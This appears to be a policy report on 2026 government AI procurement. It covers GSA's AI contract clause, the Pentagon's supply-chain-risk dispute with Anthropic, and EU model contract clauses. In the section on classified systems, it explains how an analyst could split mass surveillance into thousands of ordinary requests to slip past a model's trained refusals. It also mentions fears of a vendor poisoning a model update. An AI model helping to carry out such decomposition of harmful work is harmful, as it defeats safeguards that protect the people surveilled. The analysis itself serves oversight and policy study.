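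Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) describes the move away from this licence as one of the contractor protections in the June draft. The October clause keeps the precedence term, so it still overrides a vendor's policies and terms of service where they conflict with it, but fewer of them will conflict without the broad licence. For instance, a usage policy against covert surveillance would be overridden only if it conflicted with something the clause still requires.

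The limits on foreign components raised a different problem, because it was unclear what counted as an American AI system. The March draft defined one as a system "developed and produced in the United States" and barred any component that a foreign entity had made or controlled. Baker Botts described a typical system with an American developer, training data labelled in Kenya, open-source parts from laboratories around the world and chips made in Taiwan. In June GSA moved to an approach that the Professional Services Council, a trade association of federal contractors, welcomed as risk-based screening of foreign ownership (PSC 2026).

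The remaining dispute was over open-source software, which often has contributors in many countries. Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that objected to its possible exclusion, as Will (2026) reported in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*. The software industry group BSA asked GSA to drop the foreign restrictions on open-source components altogether. GSA agreed in part, so a prime contractor does not have to pass the foreign-control rules down for "fully open" models, whose developers publish the architecture, weights, code and data, or for other open-source components. The exception does not cover open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights but not the training code and data.

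GSA's revisions changed vendors' duties on ideology more than the government's testing for it. The March draft named "Diversity, Equity, Inclusion" as an example of ideological dogma that a system must not favour. Several companies also objected to the "unbiased AI principles" in the June version, and by October GSA had removed most mentions of the term, along with the ban on building in "partisan or ideological judgments". But the government still reserves the right to test a model for "unsolicited ideological content", and the clause doesn't appear to define that phrase. A vendor could make the required reasonable efforts towards accuracy and still do badly on the government's test.

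A vendor whose model is suspended might never learn why. Under the March draft, the government's benchmarks, test data and methods were government data, which it had no obligation to disclose. It could also choose whether to share the results with the vendor. Secrecy helps prevent vendors from tuning their models to the tests, but when the government can also suspend a model "at any time", the vendor has little basis for contesting the decision. The March and June drafts at least tied suspension to performance issues that the vendor could fix.

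GSA changed the flow-down rule more in industry's favor than any other part of the clause. The June draft divided the supply chain into developers, service providers, integrators and operators, and assigned duties by role. Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026), in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*, pointed out that these duties would reach firms that had never signed the prime contract. PSC called them unworkable for open-weight developers, who may not know which contractors use their models. Nvidia's Bruce Andrews proposed a simpler rule: "Obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship." GSA deleted the four roles and adopted something close to his rule. A subcontractor must now carry the duties if it handles government data and helps to design, build, deploy, run or monitor the model.

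The prime contractor must use "best efforts" to vet those subcontractors, and can show compliance through flow-down clauses, signed statements from the subcontractors and records of its checks. This is easier on small firms, such as the 200-person company that sells its document tool to the Department of Veterans Affairs. GSA did not grant other requests, including PSC's for a phased timetable, and made the clause effective three weeks after publishing the final text. *'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026) found that some of the companies and groups that had commented were relieved but still worried about how the clause would work in practice.

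### What a vendor learns from watching

Tillipman described the March draft in Lawfare as "governance by sledgehammer" and thought the June version far better. Her main remaining criticism, about a part of the clause that got less attention, was that GSA had restricted what vendors may do with government data without precisely defining that data.

Commercial AI agreements usually let the provider keep records of how customers use the system and use them to improve the product. A promise not to train on a customer's data covers only part of this. For example, if an agency's fraud unit normally sends an assistant 200 questions a day, and one week it sends 3,000 a day, nearly all from one regional office, the vendor can guess without reading the questions that a large investigation has begun there.

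The June draft treated logs and metadata as government data, except for technical system data such as token counts (a measure of how much text the model processes). The exception covered only records without "government usage context", which GSA had not defined. In the example, a total token count for the month would probably qualify, but a daily count for each office might not. The vendor would be the first to decide which records qualified, inside its own systems, and nothing required it to record the rule it had used or the files it had left out. The government could request existing documents but would not know which ones to ask for.

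Tillipman proposed three questions to ask about a record. Does it exist because the government used the system under this contract? Does it reveal how the government works, rather than how the software performed? If no single record does, would several together support a material inference about the government's nonpublic activities? GSA's October definition uses nearly the same criteria. It covers a record, or several taken together, that exists because of government use and either shows how the government works or supports a material inference about its nonpublic work.

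The definition leaves some of her questions open. It refers to "the Government", so a contractor still has to decide whether to judge a record by what it reveals about one agency or about the whole government. It also doesn't settle when applying a general lesson no longer counts as using government data. In her example, an agency pays a vendor to study where staff give up on a task and to improve that step. The vendor can't feed those records into its commercial product. But its engineers may learn a design principle that would help any customer, and they will keep that knowledge.

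Her suggested remedy comes from federal conflict-of-interest rules. If the same staff or systems handle both government data and general product development, the government could presume that the vendor had misused the data. The vendor could rebut this with dated product plans or proof that separate teams did the work. This seems workable, though it would cost small firms more, because they may have only one team.

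### A bad update on a $2 million order

Suppose a small firm sells an agency an assistant that answers staff questions about benefit rules. The order is worth $2 million, and the assistant runs on another company's model. On 1 June that company updates the model. On 20 June the firm runs its monthly check and finds that the share of correct answers has dropped from 90% to 78%.

The firm must tell the agency, because the October clause requires notice within seven calendar days of a material change that degrades the performance or truthfulness of the outputs. The March draft counted the seven days from when the contractor identified the change. If that still holds, the deadline is 27 June. If the firm had checked only every three months, the agency might have heard nothing until September. If the firm misses the deadline and this is a material violation of the clause, it must also report the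 violation within 72 hours.

The developer has no contract with the agency, but it handles government data because the staff's questions go to its servers. The firm therefore has to pass the clause down to the developer. If the developer agrees, the firm may hear about the next harmful update before its own check finds it. If the developer offers only its click-through terms, the clause's precedence over vendor agreements doesn't help, because it doesn't change the firm's contract with the developer. The firm can then document its efforts, choose another model or give up the sale.

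The agency may test the assistant with its own questions without waiting for the firm's notice, and may suspend the assistant at once. It can't make the developer bring back the old version, and neither can the firm unless its agreement with the developer allows this. The March draft required the contractor to make a "reasonable effort" to give the agency access to a new model alongside the old one, for 30 days before a major replacement and 15 days before a minor one. An agency that put the same hundred questions to both models would have seen the drop before its staff relied on the new version. But the draft also let the parties revise both this term and the seven-day notice in individual orders.

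If the agency terminates the order for cause, the firm can owe decommissioning costs. The cap is 25 percent of the affected order:

0.25 × $2,000,000 = $500,000

If removing the assistant and moving its records costs the agency $700,000, the firm pays at most $500,000 and the public pays the rest. If the agency had bought the assistant through two separate $1 million orders and ended only one, the cap would be $250,000. The March draft had no cap, but contractors would have owed these costs only if they had failed the neutrality and truthfulness principles. A firm that lost government data would not have owed them under that paragraph, though it could have faced other claims.

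The June draft also required written notice and a chance to fix the problem before a termination for cause. In this case the firm might avoid the bill by switching to a better model in time. The $500,000 cap is still high for a small company. If it makes a 10 percent profit on the order, the cap is two and a half times that profit.

### When an invoice becomes a false claim

The cap limits only decommissioning costs. A contractor that knowingly bills the government while hiding a serious breach may also be liable under the False Claims Act, a fraud statute that carries triple damages and a penalty for each false claim. Private people, often employees, can sue on the government's behalf. Baker Botts counts 1,297 new suits of this kind in the 2025 fiscal year and warns that one would target the company that holds the contract even when another company controls the technology.

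In the example, the firm bills about $166,667 a month. If it hid the drop in accuracy and sent four more invoices, those invoices would total about $666,667. If a court treated the assistant as worthless for those months, triple damages would be $2 million before penalties, which equals the value of the entire order.

A false statement counts under the Act only if it is material, which roughly means that it would matter to the decision to pay. In *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016), the Supreme Court called this standard "demanding" and held that the government can't meet it merely by labelling a requirement material. OMB's wording in M-26-04 therefore helps a plaintiff but doesn't decide the case. The government's response to a known breach matters more. In a 2018 case, a federal court found a breach of trade rules immaterial because the government had kept buying after learning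 of it.

The firm's notice to the agency is therefore also its best defence. If the agency reads on 27 June that accuracy has fallen to 78 percent and keeps paying, it will struggle to argue later that it would have refused to pay. GSA's October changes lower the risk further. M-26-04 concerns the unbiased AI principles, a term the clause has mostly dropped. A plaintiff will also find it harder to prove that a company made no "reasonable efforts" than that it broke a flat ban.

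A firm can't report a change under the seven-day rule until it has identified it, but the False Claims Act makes never checking the model a poor strategy. Liability under the Act depends on what the company believed when it sent the invoice, but the Act also covers companies that deliberately avoid the truth or recklessly disregard it.

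## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over permitted uses

While GSA was backing away from its demand for a licence covering any lawful purpose, the Department of Defense was defending the same demand in court. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had refused to drop two limits on their military use. The department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, labelled the company a supply-chain risk and ordered Claude removed from its systems. The department based the label on two statutes, so two courts reviewed it. One struck it down in August 2026, and the other upheld it in September.

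### Two limits in a permissive contract

Judge Rita Lin set out the undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a set of models for national-security work, through other firms' platforms. By January 2026 Anthropic's usage policy for this work allowed foreign intelligence analysis, some intelligence collection and offensive cyber operations. The policy had always barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon picks and attacks its own targets.

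For most of that time the department did not treat the limits as a danger. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

The dispute began in autumn 2025, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a department platform. The department told Anthropic to remove every restriction and let the department, its contractors and subcontractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up all but those two restrictions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued the point by email with Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the department.

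Amodei said Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, where a mistake could kill people. He objected to its use for surveillance because Congress had written the existing law before AI made it possible to learn so much about Americans from scattered data. A better model could resolve his objection to autonomous weapons, but only new legislation could resolve his objection to surveillance.

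On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, issued an AI strategy memorandum requiring "any lawful use" wording in every department contract for AI services, so Michael could no longer easily offer Anthropic an exception.

### The ultimatum and the removal order

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that other vendors had never raised them and that no vendor would have a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the term. If it refused, the department would label it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the government and its contractors. Alternatively, he might invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply it, and take Claude without the limits. Judge Lin later counted it against the government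 that these threats treated Claude as both dangerous and indispensable.

Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. He wrote that the military, not private companies, makes military decisions, but that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" grant the requested access. He had already offered to help the department move to another supplier.

The next afternoon President Trump announced on social media that every federal agency must stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies like the department. About an hour later Hegseth posted that he was directing the department to apply the label to Anthropic, and that no firm doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with the company. Read literally, this would have barred a company that sold boots to the army from buying a Claude subscription for its accountants. Government lawyers later conceded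 that Hegseth had no legal authority to impose the ban on commercial activity.

Michael signed off a four-page risk memorandum on Monday 2 March, one business day after the announcement. Hegseth made the formal determination on 3 March, and Anthropic received the letter on 4 March. That same morning Michael sent Amodei new contract wording and wrote, "I think we are very close here." On 5 March the department's chief information officer gave its branches 180 days to remove Anthropic's products and extended the ban to defence contractors' government work.

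Agencies that had no dispute with Anthropic also dropped the company. GSA suspended Claude on USAi, its platform for federal staff, and the Treasury and the State Department cut ties. One of Anthropic's partners switched to a rival model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that the measures, if they remained in force, would cost it between half and all of its defence-related revenue, and several billion dollars in 2026.

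### Two statutes and two lawsuits

Anthropic filed both of its lawsuits on 9 March. Hickey (2026) explains in *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination* that a company excluded under the 2018 statute has 60 days to petition the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, which is the only court that may hear such a case. The 2010 statute has no such provision, so Anthropic challenged its designation under that law before a trial judge in San Francisco.

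| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Enacted in 2010 for defence systems | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Whose conduct creates the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that party might do | Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, "or otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, "or otherwise manipulate" a system |
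| Court | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit only |
| Result | Label struck down, 27 August 2026 | Exclusion upheld, 25 September 2026 |

Both statutes let the department skip the usual process for banning a contractor, which gives the firm notice and a hearing. Lin found a likely reason in the 2010 law's history, which shows that Congress had in mind foreign intelligence services and terrorists, who have few rights to a hearing and little interest in one. The 2018 law had rarely been used before this case, according to the Yale Journal on Regulation.

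The first decisions went in opposite directions. On 26 March Lin issued a preliminary injunction, which blocked the government's measures while the case continued. On 8 April a D.C. Circuit panel refused to suspend the other label but agreed to hear the case quickly. MeriTalk reported that the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against court supervision of how the military obtains AI during a war.

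### Why the California court struck down the label

Lin's ruling depends partly on what Anthropic could do to a model after delivering it. Michael had warned that the company might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic submitted evidence that it cannot reach a model once the department has deployed it. A deployed model does not change, and a new version replaces it only after the department and its cloud providers have tested the new version. The government offered no rebuttal and instead raised the concern that Anthropic might secretly poison a future version. Lin answered that many defence software suppliers could in principle tamper with an update, so this risk could not explain why the department had singled out Anthropic.

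The remaining justification was distrust, but the 2010 law does not let a secretary exclude a supplier for that alone. Lin read the law's definition as covering covert attacks, whereas Anthropic had stated its terms openly and negotiated over them for months. In her view, stubborn negotiating did not make the company an adversary who may commit sabotage.

The department had also skipped safeguards in the law. Hegseth had to determine that no less intrusive measure would work, and to tell Congress which ones he had considered and why they were inadequate. His letters to Congress did not discuss this. Department rules also require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it himself while negotiating with Anthropic.

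To prove retaliation under the First Amendment, Anthropic had to show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government then had to show that it would have acted the same way without the speech. Lin found direct evidence of motive in Michael's memorandum, which attributed the rising risk partly to Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". She also held that the government violated the company's right to due process by imposing the ban without notice, since a short exchange would have cleared up its mistake about how Claude works.

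The government weakened its case further in April. While it was still defending the label, White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, a new model with advanced cybersecurity skills, and news outlets reported that the National Security Agency was deploying it.

Lin's ruling left the department free to end its contracts lawfully and choose another vendor. She also rejected one of Anthropic's claims, that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers.

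### Why the D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion

The D.C. Circuit's majority found that the same contract terms fell under the 2018 law. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes in detail the opinion, which Judge Gregory Katsas wrote and Judge Neomi Rao joined. They held that a supplier can "manipulate" a product without any bad motive. According to *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by CCIA, a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in court, the majority took "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging or controlling something, and "deny" to mean declining to allow it. Anthropic shapes what Claude will do and withholds some uses. Its reasons did not matter, because the test "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

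This reading also let the majority address the absence of a kill switch. Even if Anthropic cannot alter a deployed model, it trains each new one, and the department cannot rely on systems that "remain trapped in amber", so the risk arises at the next update. Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, adds that the judges noted occasions when Claude's built-in restrictions had stopped it from doing what government users asked. The one such episode Lin discussed involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

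The majority accepted that Hegseth could choose a "clean break" over examining every contractor's use of Claude. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Amicus Brief in Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War*, filed in support of the company, had argued that the 2018 act favours reducing risks over outright bans. The majority also held that any error in the notice given to Anthropic was harmless. The department had sent Anthropic its supporting material on 19 March, and Hegseth had refused to reconsider on 3 June after reading the company's reply.

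Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented on the meaning of the statute. She read "manipulate" alongside "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", and concluded that it covers only subversive acts carried out by deception. In her view, Congress had not meant to cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". She added that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

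Her reading fits the list of verbs better, though the majority can point out that Congress attached "maliciously" to only one of them. In practice, the majority's reading is too broad. Suppose a vendor licenses a mapping tool for 500 users and its software blocks the 501st. The vendor controls the product and declines to allow a use, so it seems to meet the definition. A secretary would still have to find that this endangered national security, but the majority gives great deference to that finding.

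The majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the older law, whose definition is narrower. The difference between the statutes cannot explain the disagreement over free speech, however. The appeals judges accepted that Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety was protected, but found that the department had acted because the company refused an essential contract term.

The order of events gives that view some support. Hegseth made the threat on 24 February, two days before Amodei's public refusal, and tied it to the contract term. But newspapers had been covering the dispute since January, and Michael's memorandum listed the publicity among his reasons. The government also told Lin that it feared tampering regardless of its contractual rights, so accepting the term would not have removed the risk it described. The refusal may well have been enough to lose Anthropic its defence contracts. But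 it is a poor explanation for the order that Lin reviewed and the D.C. Circuit did not, which extended to the Treasury and to private companies' unrelated purchases.

### The position in December 2026

The exclusion under the 2018 law remains in force, so the military and its contractors may not use Claude in defence work. Civilian agencies may buy it, because Lin's ruling struck down the other label and barred them from carrying out the president's order. They can still decline to buy it for ordinary reasons.

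Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case on 13 October. Its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* showed no decision on the petition by mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are limited evidence for a forecast, but even a modest pattern is somewhat informative because most requests for a full-court rehearing fail.

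The government had also appealed Lin's March injunction to the Ninth Circuit, which hears appeals from California. At both sides' request, that court put the case on hold until the D.C. Circuit ruled. If the two appeals courts disagree about the constitutional questions, the Supreme Court will have more reason to take the case.

### Who should decide what the military may do with a model

A vendor's limit matters most where the law sets none. For example, an analyst could buy commercial location records on 50,000 Americans and ask a model to work out who attended which protests, who met whom and who worships where. Each purchase may be legal. Before language models, the labour of reading so much material limited this kind of surveillance, and Congress has not replaced that limit with a rule. A contract that allows every lawful use would not stop the analyst. A term against mass surveillance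 might be the only written prohibition that applies.

The vendor also knows things the buyer does not. Amodei told the department that Anthropic based its proposals on its understanding of how its models fail and was not second-guessing military expertise. A weapons maker that knows its missile misfires in the cold would be expected to say so and refuse to certify it for the Arctic. NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* reports that the Pentagon has said it does not intend to use Claude for either barred purpose. If so, the two limits would have constrained it little.

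The department responds that somebody has to interpret a limit, and here that would be a private company. For example, the company would have to decide whether a system that shoots down incoming aircraft without waiting for an operator is engaged in "lethal autonomous warfare". Voters can remove a president and Congress can question a secretary, but neither can dismiss Anthropic's executives. Michael stated in a court declaration that, at a meeting on 4 December 2025, Anthropic's leaders said the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other part in operational decisions, but an officer facing an attack could reasonably find that requirement intolerable.

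An Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive mission abroad. According to Bot Mutiny's account of the September opinion, media reports in the record connected this to Palantir and the January operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic called it a misunderstanding, and Amodei confirmed to the department that the company had no objection to that use. Nobody has shown that Anthropic tried to stop anything, but a military planner who hears that a supplier is asking such questions has a legitimate reason to look for another.

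Neither side disputes the department's right to stop buying Claude. Anthropic's lawyer conceded this to the appeals judges, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). The harder problem is Claude's presence in products that other contractors sell. The government argued that its ordinary purchasing powers do not deal adequately with subcontractors. Lin replied that Michael had never raised this concern in his memorandum, and that the ordinary rules on banned suppliers do cover many subcontracts. But those rules exempt off-the-shelf commercial products, so the government's point has some merit. The department could have protected its operations with a contract clause that excluded models with unacceptable terms from its sensitive systems, without calling an American company a security threat.

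The department therefore has a strong case for choosing another supplier but a much weaker one for the label. Anthropic's limits on military use applied to the department only while it used Claude, so they ended when it excluded the company. Tillipman sees this as the weakness of governing by contract.

### What OpenAI and other suppliers accepted

Hegseth's January memorandum applies to every AI contract the department signs, so any company that has signed since then should have faced the same demand. Few of these contracts are public. Hegseth said other vendors had never raised Anthropic's concerns, but he was speaking as a negotiator, and his remark does not show what terms they obtained in private.

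OpenAI's terms are the best known. The company announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic and published an excerpt from the agreement on its website. The excerpt allows use for all lawful purposes. It bars the model from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control, and it requires intelligence work to comply with existing surveillance law. After criticism, OpenAI announced an added term barring intentional domestic surveillance of Americans.

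| Question | Anthropic's terms | OpenAI's published terms |
|---|---|---|
| General permission | Many military uses, with listed exceptions | All lawful purposes |
| Autonomous weapons | Barred by the contract itself | Barred where law or department policy requires human control |
| Surveillance of Americans | Mass surveillance barred, even if lawful | Existing law applies, with a later term against intentional domestic surveillance |
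| Effect of a change in department policy | None on the limits | May loosen the limit on weapons |

The last row matters most. If the department rewrote its policy to require less human control over weapons, OpenAI's limit would weaken too, but Anthropic's would stay the same. The department probably accepted OpenAI's limit because it gives a vendor no say over the department's decisions. The added surveillance term is stricter, although the word "intentional" leaves room for data that an agency collects on Americans while looking for something else.

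OpenAI also relied on technical safeguards. In an internal memorandum of 27 February, which The Information later published, Amodei called the deal's "safety layer" "safety theater" and accused OpenAI and the department of lying about it. OpenAI had just won the business his company lost, so his judgement should be discounted somewhat. Some OpenAI staff were also uneasy, and employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief in their personal capacities supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit.

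### What anyone can check on a classified system

Both companies' wording needs a separate means of enforcement. Judge Lin found that once Claude runs on the department's systems, Anthropic cannot see the prompts and has no technical means of enforcing its usage policy. The available controls differ in who can check them.

| Control | Who can check it | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Usage policy | The department and its contractors | Nothing directly |
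| Refusals trained into the model | Anyone who can test that version | Some individual requests |
| Risk scores attached to prompts | The department's side; Anthropic cannot read them | Nothing, since they only record |
| Approval of a new version | The department and its cloud providers | Deployment of a version that fails tests |

Trained refusals are the only control in the table that works without anyone monitoring use. They are badly suited to the surveillance example because the analyst could split the work into thousands of ordinary requests, each asking the model to summarise one person's movements. No single request would look like mass surveillance, and the pattern would be visible only in the logs, which the department holds. A refusal also applies only to that version of the model, and a department that dislikes it can ask for another version or another vendor.

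An independent reviewer could find such a pattern in the risk scores. A contract could require the department to give its inspector general, or vendor staff with security clearances, a monthly count of high-risk prompts by category. No operational detail would have to leave the classified network. But the department would have to agree to the review, and an outsider could not tell whether the logs were complete.

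Testing before deployment works well for the buyer. The department tries each Claude model on prompts that imitate real tasks and compares its answers with those of earlier models and of people. These tests can show whether a model performs the tasks or refuses them, and they offer some protection against the tampering that Michael feared. They don't show how staff use the model afterwards.

Anthropic therefore had to depend on people to tell it how the military was using Claude. In the one disputed case on record, an executive raised the matter with a contractor, and the department then cited the question as a reason to exclude the company. This gives vendors that want to keep their defence contracts good reason not to ask how the military uses their products.

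## Model clauses for buying AI in Europe, Britain and Australia

Most public buyers of AI know less than the vendor about how the system works. European governments have tried to narrow that gap with model clauses, which are standard contract terms that require a vendor to open its system to the buyer. The most influential set came from Amsterdam.

### From Amsterdam to the EU

The Public Buyers Community (2023), a network for procurement officials that the European Commission supports, dates Amsterdam's provisions to 2018, while NGI's *Public procurement conditions for trustworthy AI and algorithmic systems* puts the start of the city's work in late 2019. Amsterdam wanted to tell residents how its algorithms worked but needed its suppliers' help to do so. In *Instruments for trustworthy Algorithmic Systems*, Lydia Prinsen and Jeroen Naves (2023) present the clauses as part of a programme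 that also included an audit framework and a public register of algorithms. Prinsen managed public technology for the city, and Naves is a lawyer who worked on the clauses.

Amsterdam's approach, as set out in a version for Dutch councils, *Modelbepalingen voor gemeenten voor verantwoord gebruik van Algoritmische toepassingen*, separates three kinds of information. One, "procedural transparency", covers the system's purpose, the categories of data, the designers' choices and assumptions, and the risks they found. The council may publish all of this. Another, "technical transparency", covers the source code, the training data and performance results. The council may request these only for an audit, and must normally keep confidential material secret and destroy it afterwards. A vendor that does not want to give the council its source code can give it to an independent auditor instead, but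 must pay any extra cost.

The third kind, explainability, concerns one person's case. The vendor must help the council explain which factors mattered most and which changes in the input would have led to a different result. If a council stops someone's benefit, the vendor must supply what that person needs to contest the decision through an objection or appeal.

This arrangement makes it harder for vendors to object on grounds of trade secrecy, because only auditors receive the code. The clauses also sensibly apply whenever a council uses software to make or prepare decisions or to investigate fraud, so they cover simple statistical scores as well as neural networks.

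Naves and his colleagues then rewrote the clauses for use outside the Netherlands. They kept the terms on audits, transparency and data ownership and added duties from the draft AI Act, the EU's general law on AI. A first draft appeared in April 2023 and a fuller one that September. The European Commission's *Updated EU AI model contractual clauses* announces the current edition, which has a full version for high-risk AI, a light version for other AI and a commentary. Inside Privacy's *EU’s Community of Practice Publishes Updated AI Model Contractual Clauses* dates this edition to 5 March 2025 and describes the clauses as non-binding.

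### What the full version requires

The European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025) divides the work between supplier and buyer roughly as follows.

| Subject | What the supplier must do | What the buyer must add or decide |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | Identify risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, test the system before delivery, and keep the file current | The system's intended purpose, and whether to demand tests in its own environment |
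| Data | Check the origin of the data, and look for gaps and bias | A description of each data set |
| Documentation and logs | Hand over a technical file and instructions, and keep the logs it controls | Whether to demand live access to the logs (optional) |
| Human oversight | Build in ways to understand, override and stop the system | The specific measures |
| Accuracy | Reach an "appropriate level" | The level |
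| Explanation | Help explain individual decisions | Whether to include this clause at all |
| Audit | Provide information, staff for interviews and access to its premises | The auditor, and the money to pay for one |
| Rights in data | Use the buyer's data only for the contract, and return or destroy it on request | Any exceptions |

The Dutch municipal clauses make explanation compulsory, which was Amsterdam's most distinctive idea. The EU version that followed makes the whole article on explaining individual decisions optional, including its right to the source code, and makes public registration optional too. A buyer that deletes everything optional still gets a technical file and an audit right, but the supplier may not have to help explain a decision to stop someone's benefit.

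The risk-management article also leaves the supplier to judge whether the risk that remains after all precautions is acceptable, as it must be. If a benefits agency tolerates fewer wrongful investigations than the software company does, it has to replace this wording with its own limit. The supplier also carries out the conformity assessment before delivery, by checking its own paperwork.

The indemnity may not cover a bias claim, the kind of gap that worried the American procurement specialist who asked who would pay for one. The supplier covers claims over intellectual property, data protection "or equivalent rights", and a discrimination claim may fall outside that phrase. The clauses also set no liability cap. The Public Buyers Community's *Proposal for standard contractual clauses for the procurement of artificial intelligence* (2023) explains that they leave liability, payment and acceptance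 to the main contract, to which the buyer attaches them as a schedule.

The clauses work least well for a product built on another company's model. The data article assumes that the supplier or its subcontractors have full access to the data used to develop the system. A small firm that rents a language model does not have that access, and the clauses do not require it to pass the obligation on to the developer. The firm must describe the outside model and its licence in the technical file, so the buyer can at least see that the gap exists.

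### The blank pages at the back

A buyer has to fill in parts of the schedule before signing. Annex G, on accuracy, contains only the instruction "Describe here the required levels of accuracy." The annexes on transparency and human oversight also leave the content to the buyer, and the one on robustness and cybersecurity gives only general aims.

Suppose that 2,500 of the 100,000 claims the agency receives each year are fraudulent. Its software flags 5,000 claims, of which 1,250 are fraudulent, so it finds half the fraud. An official might write in Annex G that at least 50 percent of flagged claims must prove fraudulent. The supplier could meet that target by flagging only 1,000 claims, 500 of them fraudulent. Investigators would then open files on 500 honest people instead of 3,750, but they would miss 2,000 frauds instead of 1,250. The agency must therefore also set a target for missed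 fraud, and to check it, investigate a random sample of claims that the software did not flag. It may want separate figures by age or sex. Completing the annex requires both statistical design and a policy decision about how to weigh investigations of honest people against missed fraud.

The clauses on human oversight require the supplier to build the system so that the person supervising it can "decide, in any particular situation, not to use the AI System". The agency also has to give that person the training and time to judge when to override it. If a proper check takes 20 minutes, checking 5,000 flagged claims a year takes about 1,670 hours, roughly one full-time post.

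Abbasi, Mikkonen and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Interaction Requirements in Public Sector Procurements*, warn that a badly designed screen or time pressure can make an override useless. They suggest turning each principle into a requirement and then into an acceptance test with real users. For a case-handling system, staff must be able to override every recommendation, and the log must record both the recommendation and the final decision. Testers can check this before the agency pays. The method is conceptual and has not yet been tested in a real purchase, but it is the sort of content the empty annexes need.

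### The AI Act and its new dates

The clauses borrow most of their duties from the AI Act, which imposes its heaviest requirements on high-risk systems. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists some systems that control access to essential public services as high-risk. Duties under the Act depend on a party's role. A provider develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market, while a deployer uses it. A public buyer is normally a deployer.

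A contract can decide who writes the documentation, who keeps the logs and who may read them, but it can't turn a provider into a deployer. Okoro and Radeljić (2026), in *The EU AI Act Beyond Europe*, note that a contract clause does not by itself bring a party under every statutory obligation, and that an organisation may acquire a provider's responsibilities by substantially modifying a system or changing its purpose. If a city buys software to sort incoming post and then uses it to rank benefit claimants for investigation, the city may become the provider of a high-risk system, even if its contract names the supplier as responsible. In that case, the supplier might still owe the city help under the contract, but the regulator would hold the city responsible.

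Lawmakers have postponed the high-risk duties. The amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, gives the new dates. Rules for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include access to public benefits, apply from 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned. Rules for AI built into the regulated products in Annex I apply from 2 August 2028.

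The Act's high-risk duties may apply even later to older systems used by public bodies. The Act generally does not apply to a system already on the market until its design changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities also have a final deadline, which is 2 August 2030 in the amended text in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*. An agency could therefore start using a fraud score in March 2027, never significantly change it, and run it for almost three and a half years before the high-risk duties apply.

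During that time the contract may be the only source of those particular duties, although data protection and equality law still apply. This makes the clauses more useful than their drafters could have expected in 2023, when Prinsen and Naves already recommended them as a way to reduce risks before the Act applied. A term that merely requires a supplier to "comply with the AI Act" adds little before December 2027, since the supplier can answer that most of the high-risk rules do not yet apply. The EU clauses set out the duties to keep logs, test the system and correct faults, so a supplier owes them from the date in the contract.

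### Britain and Australia

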